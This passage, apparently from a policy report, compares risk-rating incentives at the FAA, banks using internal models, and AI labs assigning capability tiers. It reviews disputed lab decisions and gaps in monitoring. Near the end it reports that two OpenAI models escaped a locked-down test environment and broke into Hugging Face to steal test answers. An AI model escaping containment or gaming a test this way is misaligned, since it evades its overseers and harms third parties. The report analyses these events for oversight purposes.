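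Most of the controls required at high are also required at moderate, so a shortfall of 11 percent could be a much larger share of the controls that the high rating adds. In NIST's current baselines, high has only 83 more items than moderate. If all 41 gaps were among those items, the average system would lack about half of the extra protection intended at high. The true share is probably smaller, because some of the gaps may be in controls that the systems needed even at moderate. At least one of the auditors' examples, penetration testing, is required only at high.

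The count could also be too low, because it came from the FAA's own documents. MeriTalk's *FAA Falls Short on Securing 45 Critical Systems, OIG Says* reports that those documents were out of date for 38 of the 45 systems. The auditors found that the FAA had marked some controls as implemented when they did not meet the requirements. For 15 systems, the FAA had chosen the controls from an edition of NIST's catalog that NIST replaced in 2020.

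The FAA was also slow to tell the department about known weaknesses, which it recorded in its own tool and then copied by hand into the department's official database. MeriTalk reports that 14 of the 17 surveillance systems and every automation, communications, navigation and weather system had vulnerabilities that the FAA had not properly tracked in the official database. These make up 42 of the 45 systems. The department therefore had an incomplete view of the risks to systems it had spent years trying to get the FAA to rate correctly.

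FedScoop's *FAA at higher risk of cyberattack given lagging security, transparency, watchdog finds* reports that the FAA blamed limited funding, technical constraints and the complexity of its operations. The agency said many existing systems would need major modifications or replacement, causing cost overruns and delays. It still accepted all four of the inspector general's recommendations and promised to carry them out by December 31, 2026, more than twenty years after the first finding.

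FDD rejects the explanation because the FAA failed to install new equipment and was also working from outdated standards. The objection is fair for the paperwork, since an agency can update a security plan or enter a vulnerability in the right database without a new radar. It is weaker for the missing controls, because equipment designed decades ago may not support modern access restrictions, and the FAA cannot easily switch off air traffic control while it makes repairs.

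### Whether cost kept the ratings low

The FAA kept its air traffic control systems rated below high-impact for more than a decade after a public finding faulted the ratings. Cost is an obvious possible reason, but the published audits do not establish it.

The FAA often cited money when it explained delays. In 2006 it blamed a lack of funds for slow progress on security reviews and on plans for long outages, according to DOT OIG. In 2015 GAO examined 147 planned security fixes on four air traffic systems and found that the FAA had missed the deadline for 58 of them. Officials told GAO that programs lacked the money and staff to finish on time, and that their managers did not hold system owners accountable for delays. These statements explain why the FAA was slow to fix weaknesses it had already recorded, but not why it chose a particular rating.

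The 19 high ratings from 2007 are some evidence against the cost theory. If the FAA had wanted only to avoid the high baseline, it could have rated its procurement system and office networks lower too. A supporter of the theory could reply that the baseline is much cheaper to apply to an office network than to an air traffic control system. GAO said the Host Computer's design was more than 40 years old, and adding controls to such a machine might require replacing it.

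The FAA also probably did not carefully calculate what it would save. In 2008 it had no cost estimate for 1,703 of its 3,049 known security weaknesses, or 56 percent, according to DOT OIG. An owner does not need an exact estimate to know that a high rating will cost more than a moderate one, so a general reluctance to spend could still have influenced the ratings. But the managers may simply have believed their argument about redundancy. They might also have kept the old ratings because nobody with authority over them insisted on a change.

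The 2018 appeals could help settle the question. If the owners argued mainly that a failure would do less harm than the FAA thought, they were disputing the rating on its merits, but if they argued that they could not afford the controls, they were asking for a lower rating on grounds that FIPS 199 does not recognize.

An AI company also has to decide what counts as one system. It may run many thousands of copies of a model at once, and one copy alone may be able to do little harm. But the copies share the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so a trick that gets past one copy's safeguards will often work on the rest. A company that chose a tier by considering one copy at a time would repeat the FAA's error and have less time to correct it. Even if it raised a low rating ten times as fast as the FAA did, the correction would take more than a year, and by then it would probably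 have released several successors to the model. The FAA kept its ratings low even though it had no competitors or product to sell and an inspector general audited its department every year. AI companies have stronger reasons than the FAA to rate low, and no inspector general audits them.

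## Whether low ratings are mistakes or strategy

The FAA's record shows how long a low rating can last, but not why officials chose it. A single case rarely reveals the motive, because an owner who misjudges a system and an owner who wants to save money may give it the same rating. Motives are easier to infer from a large number of ratings. Honest mistakes should fall both above and below the right tier, while strategic ratings should tend to be too low, especially where the higher tier costs more.

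Suppose an auditor finds ten systems in the wrong tier, all rated too low. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go in either direction, the chance of this would be (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. The auditor could reasonably conclude that something was pushing the ratings down.

Honest errors can push ratings in either direction, depending on whether owners more often forget types of information or misjudge their ratings. Under the high-water mark, a system takes the highest rating on its list, so forgetting one type of information can only lower the system's rating or leave it unchanged. Misjudging the ratings tends to raise it. Suppose a system deserves a moderate rating for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the owner has an independent 10 percent chance of rating each one too high and a 10 percent chance of rating it too low. The overall rating is too high if any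 of the three is, which happens 27 percent of the time. It is too low only if all three are, which happens 0.1 percent of the time.

A better test is whether ratings change with the cost of a higher tier. *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (Colliard, 2015) sets out the logic for banks, which may use their own risk models to calculate their capital requirements. If a bank's estimates are poor because of honest mistakes, its choice of model should not depend on how much it could gain from optimistic estimates. But a strategic bank should pick a more optimistic model when customers want more loans or when regulators raise capital requirements. Similarly, an official who forgets about a payroll file will forget it whether the next tier costs $10,000 or $10 million.

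Even this test can mislead, because the systems that cost the most to protect are often the most complicated, and people make more honest mistakes about complicated systems. Ideally, several people facing different costs would rate the same system.

### Audits that could find only low ratings

We can't learn anything from the direction of the errors if auditors look for only one kind. The Department of Transportation required at least a moderate confidentiality rating for every system that held personal data. In 2006, according to DOT OIG, 28 such systems broke this rule. Their owners had rated 18 of them low and had not rated the other 10. A year later, the auditors found low ratings for 11 of the 110 systems with personal data that they examined.

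All 11 of those errors were ratings that were too low, but the auditors were only checking ratings against a minimum. If owners had also rated another 11 systems high when moderate was enough, those systems would have passed and the auditors would have reported the same figures. If errors in either direction were equally likely, 11 out of 11 would be too low by chance only once in 2,048 times, but that calculation assumes an audit that can detect both kinds.

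The FAA gave a low rating to only 1 of its 47 systems with personal data, while the Office of the Secretary gave one to 7 of 23. The FAA thus followed the personal-data rule almost perfectly, even though it would not rate air traffic control high. Cost may explain the difference, because raising a system's confidentiality rating to moderate adds nothing to its control baseline if the system is already rated moderate for integrity or availability. But the personal-data rule was also much clearer. It left owners nothing to judge, whereas the department's policy on critical infrastructure was still a draft.

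### Backlogs and incomplete forms

The Tennessee Valley Authority is a federally owned power utility. For *Information Systems Categorization Process* (2019), auditors from its Office of the Inspector General interviewed staff, sat in on a rating meeting, searched the utility's inventory and read the rating records of 37 systems. They found that 75 websites, 19 systems related to private information and 46 components of larger systems had no rating, which staff blamed on a backlog.

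The auditors also could not confirm that TVA had considered the system-wide factors that NIST lists, such as the effect of collecting many records in one place or of losing the system permanently. Staff said they had considered these factors, but the records mostly did not mention them. Most of the factors are reasons to raise a rating, so an owner who skips them will tend to rate a system too low unintentionally. TVA had properly documented connections to other systems for four of its critical-infrastructure systems, but not for six others.

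TVA's practice of reviewing low-rated systems last sounds reasonable, but it could also bias ratings downward. NIST advises agencies to revisit ratings at least every three years, and TVA had let three systems go past that interval because they were already rated low. Staff planned to review them after the high and moderate systems and those with no rating.

Suppose an agency has wrongly rated 10 systems moderate instead of low, and another 10 low instead of moderate. It reviews the systems rated moderate first and corrects 8 of the 10 errors there. Of the 12 errors that remain, 10 are ratings that are too low. If errors were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that lopsided toward low ratings would happen only about 2 percent of the time. An auditor who saw only the remaining errors might therefore suspect the agency of underrating systems on purpose, when the imbalance came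 from reviewing them in a sensible order.

The National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) had even poorer records. According to the NARA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NARA's Information System Inventory* (2016), the agency's master list gave no rating for 47 of its 67 systems. When the auditors surveyed NARA's offices, staff named 142 systems, more than twice as many as on the list. The list also gave the agency's main network a low rating, although the office in charge of the network told the auditors it was rated moderate.

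Some system owners at NARA had used an official form that omitted some of NIST's information types, and others had not used the federal standard at all. Owners the auditors questioned about their ratings said they had used their "best judgment." An incomplete form can easily lead to a low rating under the high-water mark, but guesswork could produce a rating that is too high or too low. The auditors warned that a wrong rating can waste money on too much protection or leave a system with too little. They did not work out the right tier for each system, so their figures do not show which error was more common.

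Most of these findings concern missing ratings and poor records, and none of the auditors tested for a motive. Backlogs and bad forms are plausible explanations, and the auditors proposed better forms, inventories and schedules as remedies. Still, a backlog postpones the cost of controls, and an owner who deliberately rated a system low would benefit from a process that didn't record the reasons for the rating. The audits are therefore weak evidence for either mistakes or strategy.

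### Why banks are easier to test

Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Holding more capital is costly. Under the international Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank may use its own models to estimate the chance that a borrower will default within a year. A formula turns that estimate into the capital the bank must hold for the loan. A bank that makes a borrower look safer can hold less capital, much as a system owner who chooses a lower impact level needs fewer controls.

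The default estimate describes the borrower rather than the loan. Under the usual contracts, a company that defaults on one loan defaults on all of them, so every bank that lends to it is estimating the same risk. But a bank close to its minimum capital has more to gain from a low estimate than one with plenty to spare.

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used this difference to test for motive. They worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and could see confidential reports on large loans that several banks had made jointly. Their sample covered 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. For each loan in each quarter, they calculated:

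deviation = the bank's default estimate − the median estimate for the same loan

The most optimistic bank's estimates were on average 25 percent below the median, and the most cautious bank's were 69 percent above it. Differences in both directions could be honest disagreement, but banks with less capital tended to report lower estimates. For each percentage point less in a bank's capital ratio, its default estimates were about 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole loan portfolios, Plosser and Santos found a gap of up to 1 percentage point between banks with low and high capital. For comparison, cutting an estimate from 1.5 to 0.8 percent would reduce the capital needed for an average loan by about a sixth.

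The relationship was stronger for loans that made up a large part of a bank's portfolio, where a low estimate would save more. It was also stronger for private companies, where outsiders know less and banks have more room for judgment.

Plosser and Santos considered several innocent explanations for why banks with less capital reported lower risk. Each bank's own estimates tended to be lower in periods when it had less capital, which would not be expected if some banks were simply bolder than others and sincerely saw less risk. The pattern was even stronger among banks that had just arranged a loan and so could not easily stay out of it, which makes it less likely that low-capital banks were just joining loans they considered unusually safe. Low-capital banks' default estimates were also worse at explaining the interest rates those banks charged, which suggests that the banks set prices using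 information they left out of their reports to regulators.

The method compares each bank's estimate with the median, so it would detect nothing if every bank underestimated a borrower's risk by the same amount. Half of the loans had only two banks reporting, so if one looked optimistic relative to the median, the other had to look cautious. Some of the banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their capital. Plosser and Santos argue that these banks still had a reason to develop favorable models, but it was a weaker one.

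### German loans under two sets of rules

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) filled part of this gap by comparing German banks' default estimates with actual defaults. It examined 45 banks that adopted the model-based rules. Supervisors had to approve each model before a bank could use it to set capital, so the banks switched one portfolio at a time. During the switch, the same bank had some loans whose default estimates determined its capital and others whose estimates did not.

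| Average, 2008–2012 | Estimate did not set capital | Estimate set capital |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate the banks estimated | 2.6 percent | 1.8 percent |
| Actual default rate | 2.2 percent | 2.6 percent |
| Interest rate charged | 7.9 percent | 8.8 percent |

The banks slightly overestimated defaults when their estimates had no effect on capital, but underestimated defaults by about a third when their estimates did affect it. They also charged more interest on the loans whose estimates affected capital, which suggests they knew those loans were riskier.

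Because the two groups might have contained different kinds of borrower, Behn and his coauthors compared loans to companies that had borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, with one loan under each set of rules. The estimates that determined capital were still 22 to 29 percent lower than the others. Correcting them would raise the required capital for a typical loan by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

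Under the capital formula, a small reduction in the default estimate saves far more capital when the borrower already looks safe, so a bank that lowers its estimates strategically should lower them most for those borrowers. As another test, Behn and colleagues divided the loans under the new rules into four equal groups by reported risk.

| Reported risk | Actual defaults as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100 unsecured, using the estimate | Capital per €100 unsecured, using actual defaults |
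|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | About 9 | €1.9 | €6.1 |
| Second quarter | 4.5 | €3.9 | €7.8 |
| Third quarter | 2.7 | €6.7 | €9.4 |
| Highest quarter | 1.2 | €13.5 | €14.3 |

By this calculation, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, 76 percent more than the rules required.

Honest errors could explain part of the pattern in the table. If estimates are noisy, loans with accidentally low estimates will tend to land in the lowest group, which will then have more defaults than the banks expected. Loans with accidentally high estimates should land in the top group, which should then have fewer defaults than expected. But the banks underestimated defaults in that group too, so noise cannot be the whole explanation.

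The American study found almost the reverse, with low-capital banks lowering their estimates more for risky borrowers. Plosser and Santos reasoned that a bank must cut a high estimate by more percentage points to save the same amount of capital. Both results could be true, because Plosser and Santos measured the bias in percentage points, while much of the German evidence is on bias in proportion to the estimate. But the riskiness of the borrower is not a very demanding test if researchers can read either pattern as a sign of strategy. The results on bank capital are stronger evidence, because both studies predicted and found the same pattern. In Germany, banks with less capital gave lower estimates for the same company in the same year, and so did banks that depended more on lending for their income.

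### Whether the banks meant to do it

The German banks do not seem to have rewritten their old estimates, since an existing loan's estimate did not change significantly when the loan moved to the new rules. The bias was larger in new loans. The banks underestimated 2009 defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. For 2010 defaults, the difference was about 1 point. Behn and colleagues suggest that bankers may have stopped entering unfavorable impressions of a borrower, such as doubts about its managers, into the models. Supervisors would find this much harder to notice than a sudden cut in thousands of existing estimates.

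A bank could also have reported low estimates without anyone deliberately lowering them. Suppose several banks honestly estimate the same company's risk, and the most optimistic one offers the best terms and wins the loan. Only the winner then reports an estimate for that loan, so the reported figure will usually be too low. Behn and colleagues cannot rule out this "winner's curse," but they doubt that it fully explains the low estimates, because the banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer. A bank that sincerely thought a borrower was unusually safe would be more likely to charge that borrower less.

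This answer depends heavily on the interest rates, which the researchers inferred from repayment schedules and company accounts for only 11,759 yearly loan observations, a small fraction of the total. Interest rates also reflect more than one borrower's chance of default, such as the risk that many loans will default together in a recession, for which investors want more compensation. But loans under the new rules defaulted more often in both the downturn and the recovery, which makes that explanation less likely.

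There is some evidence against the idea that supervisors caused the problem by forcing banks to keep using approved models that had gone out of date. If they had, banks with more freedom should have done better. Some of the German banks could estimate only the chance of default, while others could also estimate how much they would lose if a borrower defaulted. Loans from the second group had lower capital requirements and higher losses. This comparison is less certain than the main result, because it did not hold up reliably once the researchers controlled for differences between banks and borrowers.

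Behn and colleagues describe banks as "optimizing" the rules and do not accuse them of fraud. The evidence supports this more modest claim. Risk estimates were lower where banks gained more from low ones, a pattern that honest mistakes should not produce. Some individual bankers may still not have known they were contributing to a bias.

Later work has mostly supported this reading. Plosser and Santos (2018) kept their main findings in the published version of their study, *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) reviewed the wider evidence in *Model-Based Capital Regulation* and concluded that large banks had often exploited their freedom over models to reduce their capital. Regulators also came to see the variation between banks' models as a problem. In 2017 they agreed on minimum values for default estimates and a limit on how much capital a bank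 could save by using its own models.

### From bank loans to federal systems and AI models

The same test is harder to apply to federal systems than to bank loans because each system usually has one owner and one rating, with no second rating from someone with a different budget. The nearest substitute would be to compare similar systems across agencies, since many run payroll or email systems with similar information. If agencies with tighter security budgets consistently gave their systems lower ratings, that would suggest strategy. But two payroll systems are less comparable than two estimates of one company's chance of default, and agencies may not know what better protection would cost, as the FAA often did not.

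The test is harder still for AI models, because two developers never rate the same model. Each also writes its own thresholds, so a gap between their ratings could reflect the models, the thresholds or the companies' motives. Behn and colleagues could also compare hundreds of thousands of observations with actual defaults, whereas a developer may rate only a few models a year. If a model wrongly placed in a low tier never causes a disaster, no one may ever discover the error.

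Colliard identifies a similar problem with estimates of rare, severe bank losses. A regulator may learn that such an estimate was too optimistic only when the losses arrive, and by then the bank may have failed and be impossible to punish. The studies of ordinary loans could detect bias because companies default every year, but AI developers set their highest tiers for events that may happen once or not at all.

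The size of the banks' bias does not carry over directly to AI companies either. A bank saves a little capital with each small reduction in its estimate, while an AI company saves nothing unless the model drops below a threshold. Suppose a developer shaded its test scores by 25 percent, about as much as the German banks shaded their estimates. A model that truly scored 20 percent above the threshold would appear to be 10 percent below it and get the lower tier. Only models that truly scored less than a third above the threshold would be rated wrongly, so a company could have a strong bias and still rate most of its models correctly.

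The banking finding most relevant to AI companies is that people in a supervised industry gave lower estimates when doing so saved their employer money. The banks did this even though supervisors had approved their models and could compare the estimates with later defaults. AI companies face less supervision, and under the incentive model described earlier, they can save a great deal by avoiding a higher tier. But some of them may care more about safety than a bank cares about its regulator's capital formula. The banking evidence is therefore a reason to suspect that AI companies lean toward low ratings, but it doesn't measure whether or how much they do.

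The German interest rates suggest another way to look for deliberate underrating. When the banks set rates for their own purposes, they revealed how risky they thought a borrower was. An AI company may similarly reveal how dangerous it thinks a model is when it decides how closely to watch its own staff's use of the model, or which internal systems the model may access. If the company regularly took precautions that made sense only for a more dangerous model than its published tier implied, an auditor would have evidence that it did not believe its own rating.

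## Whether AI labs have rated their models too low

AI developers have published far too few ratings for the kind of statistical test that exposed the German banks. The best evidence is a handful of decisions that critics have challenged, plus a few in which a company chose a higher tier than it had to. The Midas Project records many of the disputed decisions on its Watchtower dashboard, and Gallagher summarizes the main findings. The exact wording of each company's policy is important because critics can hold a company only to what it promised.

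### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, broke the clearest rule. The Risk Management Framework that xAI (2025) published on August 20, 2025, does not sort models into tiers as OpenAI's does. For the risk of losing control of a model, it sets a single limit for deployment: "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK." MASK is a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when someone pressures it to lie. The limit was lenient, since a model that lied in 49 percent of the tests would pass.

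Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported that a new coding model had scored 71.9 percent. xAI released the model anyway, explaining that the score raised no serious concerns because the model was built for coding and few people were expected to use it as a general assistant. xAI also said the model was weaker than its existing Grok 4 at tasks useful for hacking or making weapons.

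The framework contains no exception for coding models. In the same model card, xAI said it ran most of the usual tests because customers could use Grok Code Fast 1 as a general-purpose chatbot. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is probably greater with a coding agent, which acts on its own, than with a chatbot. xAI's point about the test was reasonable, because it ran MASK without the software tools the model would normally use. But xAI could have written an exemption into the framework less than a week earlier, before critics had a score to compare it with.

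The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (2025) credits the discovery to the watchdog AI Lab Watch, whose founder, Zach Stein-Perlman, accused xAI of breaking its policy "quietly." However, xAI had published the number. SB 53 was not yet in force, so California could not have fined xAI for departing from its own framework.

xAI in effect narrowed its limit after seeing the result. According to Gallagher, a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just inside the limit. One score in that position could easily be luck or honest improvement, but a run of them would suggest that xAI was adjusting its models or its tests to pass.

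### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on February 5, 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The rating was cautious. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold but could not rule it out. The model had passed all three of OpenAI's warning tests, which cover hacking puzzles, flaws in real web applications and attacks on simulated networks. It completed 12 of the 15 simulated attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. But the security company Irregular found that it solved none of the challenges in a separate test of multi-stage attacks, a result OpenAI could have cited in favor of a lower tier.

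The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without one of the safeguards that a High cybersecurity rating requires, protection against the model's own misbehavior inside the company. OpenAI replied that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the protection only when a model with High hacking ability could also work independently for long periods, which it calls long-range autonomy. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

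*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and found nothing ambiguous. Gallagher notes that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project also argued that, even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. OpenAI published its interpretation in the system card on the day the model came out.

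OpenAI's evidence on autonomy was weak. The company conceded that it had no robust test for autonomy and relied on substitutes and the judgment of its own experts. But according to the system card, OpenAI's testers thought the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy," and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making new discoveries after tens of hours of work on difficult hacking tasks. These observations make it hard to be confident that the model couldn't have carried out a long project inside OpenAI without help, though neither proves that it could have.

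OpenAI applied two different burdens of proof to the same model. It chose the higher tier for hacking because it could not rule the ability out, but it skipped a safeguard because nobody had demonstrated the model's autonomy. If OpenAI had treated autonomy as cautiously as hacking, it would have needed the disputed protections even on its own reading of the framework.

To address the risk, OpenAI had monitored its employees' use of its coding models for five months. But it reviewed their activity only afterward, and it admitted that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use. The complaint is therefore that OpenAI assigned the right tier without putting all of that tier's safeguards in place, and narrowed the requirement when someone might notice the gap.

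The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No regulator appears to have ruled publicly on the accusation since. The same dispute might not fall under SB 53 today, because OpenAI's newer compliance framework does not tie specific safeguards to risk tiers.

### Gemini 3 Deep Think

A week after the Codex release, on February 12, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model uses more computing power on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) promises a further risk assessment when a new version has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance." Google released the update without publishing a further assessment.

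When the Midas Project asked about this, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluation of that model still applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run more safety tests and that these confirmed the update was safe to launch. Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on an unannounced model all week while Google cited Gemini 3 Pro's evaluation.

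Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives each side some support. It describes 3.1 Pro as based on Gemini 3 Pro, so Gallagher's phrase "an entirely new model" may be too strong. But the company also reported a full evaluation that focused on Deep Think, and some of the gains were considerable. On a set of AI research tasks, the average score rose from 1.04 to 1.27 times a human baseline. In one task, the model cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 seconds for the human reference solution. These results fit the framework's description of a material increase in performance.

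Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached any critical capability level. If that is correct, the old evaluation gave the right tier, and users were in no more danger than Google had assumed. The complaint is that Google kept an old rating after a large change and could not show the public at the time that it still held.

The old evaluation was a particularly poor guide to hacking ability. DeepMind's alert thresholds are supposed to leave a safety margin that lasts until the next regular test, but Gemini 3 Pro had already passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. In further testing, 3.1 Pro was better at hacking than its predecessor but still below the critical level. It was no more capable with Deep Think, and did considerably worse with it once the testers accounted for the higher running costs.

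Google could also argue that Deep Think mostly made it easier to use more computing power on a question, which a determined user could already have done by running the old model many times. That argument would have been a reason to test Gemini 3 Pro with more computing power. Google has since revised its rules, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 version, finds that they make it easier to understand when and how the company reassesses new model versions.

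### Anthropic's survey of its staff

Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of the risk from automated research relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees that METR criticized. That month, Anthropic also judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its old threshold, the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work.

Anthropic's staff use its models every day and may notice weaknesses that a formal test would miss. For biological weapons, the company has tasks it can score. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists long virology assignments among the tests that Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Scored tests of research ability become less useful once models do well on nearly all of them, and asking experienced users is then sensible.

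But 16 people is a small sample. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and all of them had said the model was below the threshold, as many as 17 percent of the wider staff could still have disagreed, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A larger survey would reduce that uncertainty, but it wouldn't remove the conflict of interest, since the respondents would still work for the company that a higher rating would burden. The 16 respondents may also have had different ideas of what "fully automate" means. Outsiders could check the answers better if Anthropic published a list of ordinary research tasks the model had failed.

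Anthropic may have favored the lower tier for Opus 4.6 when the evidence was ambiguous. Its old policy required the company to show that a model was below the threshold, and a small survey is weak evidence of that. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the threshold without settling whether the model had crossed it. Still, METR agreed with Anthropic's rating of the risk, and there is no good evidence that Opus 4.6 could have replaced a junior researcher.

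### The models that broke into Hugging Face

The most serious challenge to a tier came in July 2026 and concerned OpenAI's High rating for its newly released model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol and a stronger unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a locked-down test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

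Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach Critical by exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened systems, or by carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said in Nolan's July article for *Fortune* that on a plain reading the models had reached Critical, because they worked alone over a weekend, tried different approaches and combined several unknown flaws. Calvin agreed, and asked whether OpenAI disputed it.

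OpenAI did not answer that question. It told Nolan that it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. On August 7 it said it had assessed its previous models, including Sol, as High rather than Critical. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model. OpenAI later described Astra as the first model it had rated Critical, so it never publicly gave the unreleased model that rating.

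Johnston acknowledged that OpenAI could dispute the point, because the flaws used in the break-in may not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. That matters for the part of the definition about unknown flaws, but the part about new attack strategies does not mention severity. Whether the break-in meets that second part depends on whether Hugging Face counts as a hardened target and whether the attack was new enough. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the break-in did not cross the line, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold works.

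Two models took part in the attack, which complicates the rating. OpenAI rates each model separately, so it could conclude that neither could have carried out the attack alone. The FAA used similar reasoning about air traffic control systems. If the models can work together in practice, the pair may be Critical even if each model is only High.

A reasonable criticism of OpenAI is that it left the unreleased model's rating undecided after the break-in. It can't fairly be blamed for not rating the model beforehand, because the models were being tested at the time. A Critical rating in July would have required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did pause some training after the break-in, but it chose the length and scope itself.

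The break-in also weakened OpenAI's defense of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's models had now reportedly worked alone for days, and Johnston asked where the safeguards for models with long-range autonomy were. In August OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all training and internal use of models with tools. It later said the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, OpenAI had effective safeguards but had not applied them where it was testing its most dangerous models.

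Of the disputed cases, this one has the strongest evidence that the tier was too low. The evidence is not conclusive, because OpenAI's definition leaves several terms open to interpretation and outsiders have only a partial account of what each model did. The California attorney general's investigation may produce a fuller account.

### Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI handled its next model, Astra, very differently. On August 6, 2026, after several days of internal tests, it concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

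On September 1 OpenAI confirmed the rating. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than Sol on this version, and also found and used two unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it escaped from a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

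OpenAI could have defended a lower rating of High. Its definition of the higher tier requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, and the evidence it described covers only two, a browser and an operating system. A later test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, supported the higher rating.

The timing probably made it easier for OpenAI to declare Astra Critical. Between August 7 and September 1, OpenAI treated the model as possibly Critical, holding back some work while continuing smaller training runs under stricter controls. By the time it declared the model Critical, it also believed the safeguards were good enough for release, so the requirement to halt had little practical effect. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after its first warning.

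Even so, the rating disrupted OpenAI's work. On August 18, many Astra projects were still waiting for more secure computing environments, and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. OpenAI restarted a large run on August 28. It said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." Some of this would have happened anyway, because OpenAI had imposed a two-week pause in response to the break-in and applied many of the new rules to other models. The disruptions most clearly tied to the rating are the pause in Astra work, the extra monitoring and the limits on who could use the model for advanced hacking. OpenAI also warned customers that its checks might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

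### Other reasons to rate a model high

A high rating can also be good advertising, because a company that warns the public about its model's hacking ability is also telling customers and investors how capable the model is. OpenAI gave the news about Astra first to a reporter, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and publicized it almost four weeks before the release. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced the High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex while the company was trying to regain its lead in AI coding.

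Publicity does not explain the pauses well. OpenAI could have attracted the same headlines by announcing the danger and continuing all its training runs. Most of the work it stopped was internal and invisible to customers, and the pauses gave competitors time. But OpenAI had other reasons to be careful with Astra. If it had rated Astra High a few weeks after the break-in and the model had then attacked someone, regulators and victims would have had a strong case against the company. Restricting the most dangerous abilities to approved users may also help OpenAI sell them to security companies.

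The rating for GPT-5.3-Codex was less burdensome. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI at first withheld full access through its API, which businesses use to build a model into their own products and run it at scale. It also required some security professionals to join a program for vetted users. Its new monitoring system raised many false alarms. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, only about 37 percent of the user prompts it flagged, and 24 percent of the model responses it flagged, belonged to the categories it was looking for. OpenAI accepted these false alarms, which could annoy some legitimate customers, to avoid missing dangerous requests.

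The other main example is from May 2025, when Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. The safeguards took a lot of work but did not stop the release. Anthropic also had a reputation for safety to protect, and adopting the safeguards early gave it practice before a clearly dangerous model arrived. But no attack or public scandal had forced Anthropic to act, as the break-in arguably forced OpenAI, so its decision is somewhat better evidence that a lab is willing to give its own model a higher rating.

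In all three cases, the company had the required safeguards ready, or nearly so, when it announced the higher tier. Companies may therefore rate their models honestly when they can meet the higher tier's requirements. These cases don't show what a company would do if the higher tier kept it from releasing a new model for a year.

| Model | Company's decision | Main complaint | Form of avoidance alleged | Known cost of the decision |
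|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Applied ASL-3 as a precaution | None about the tier | None | Months of work on security and misuse defenses |
| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | Released it at 71.9 percent dishonesty | Broke a 50 percent limit | Narrowing the limit | None known |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Rated it High as a precaution | Lacked a required safeguard | Missing safeguards, narrower requirement | Limited API access, more checks on users |
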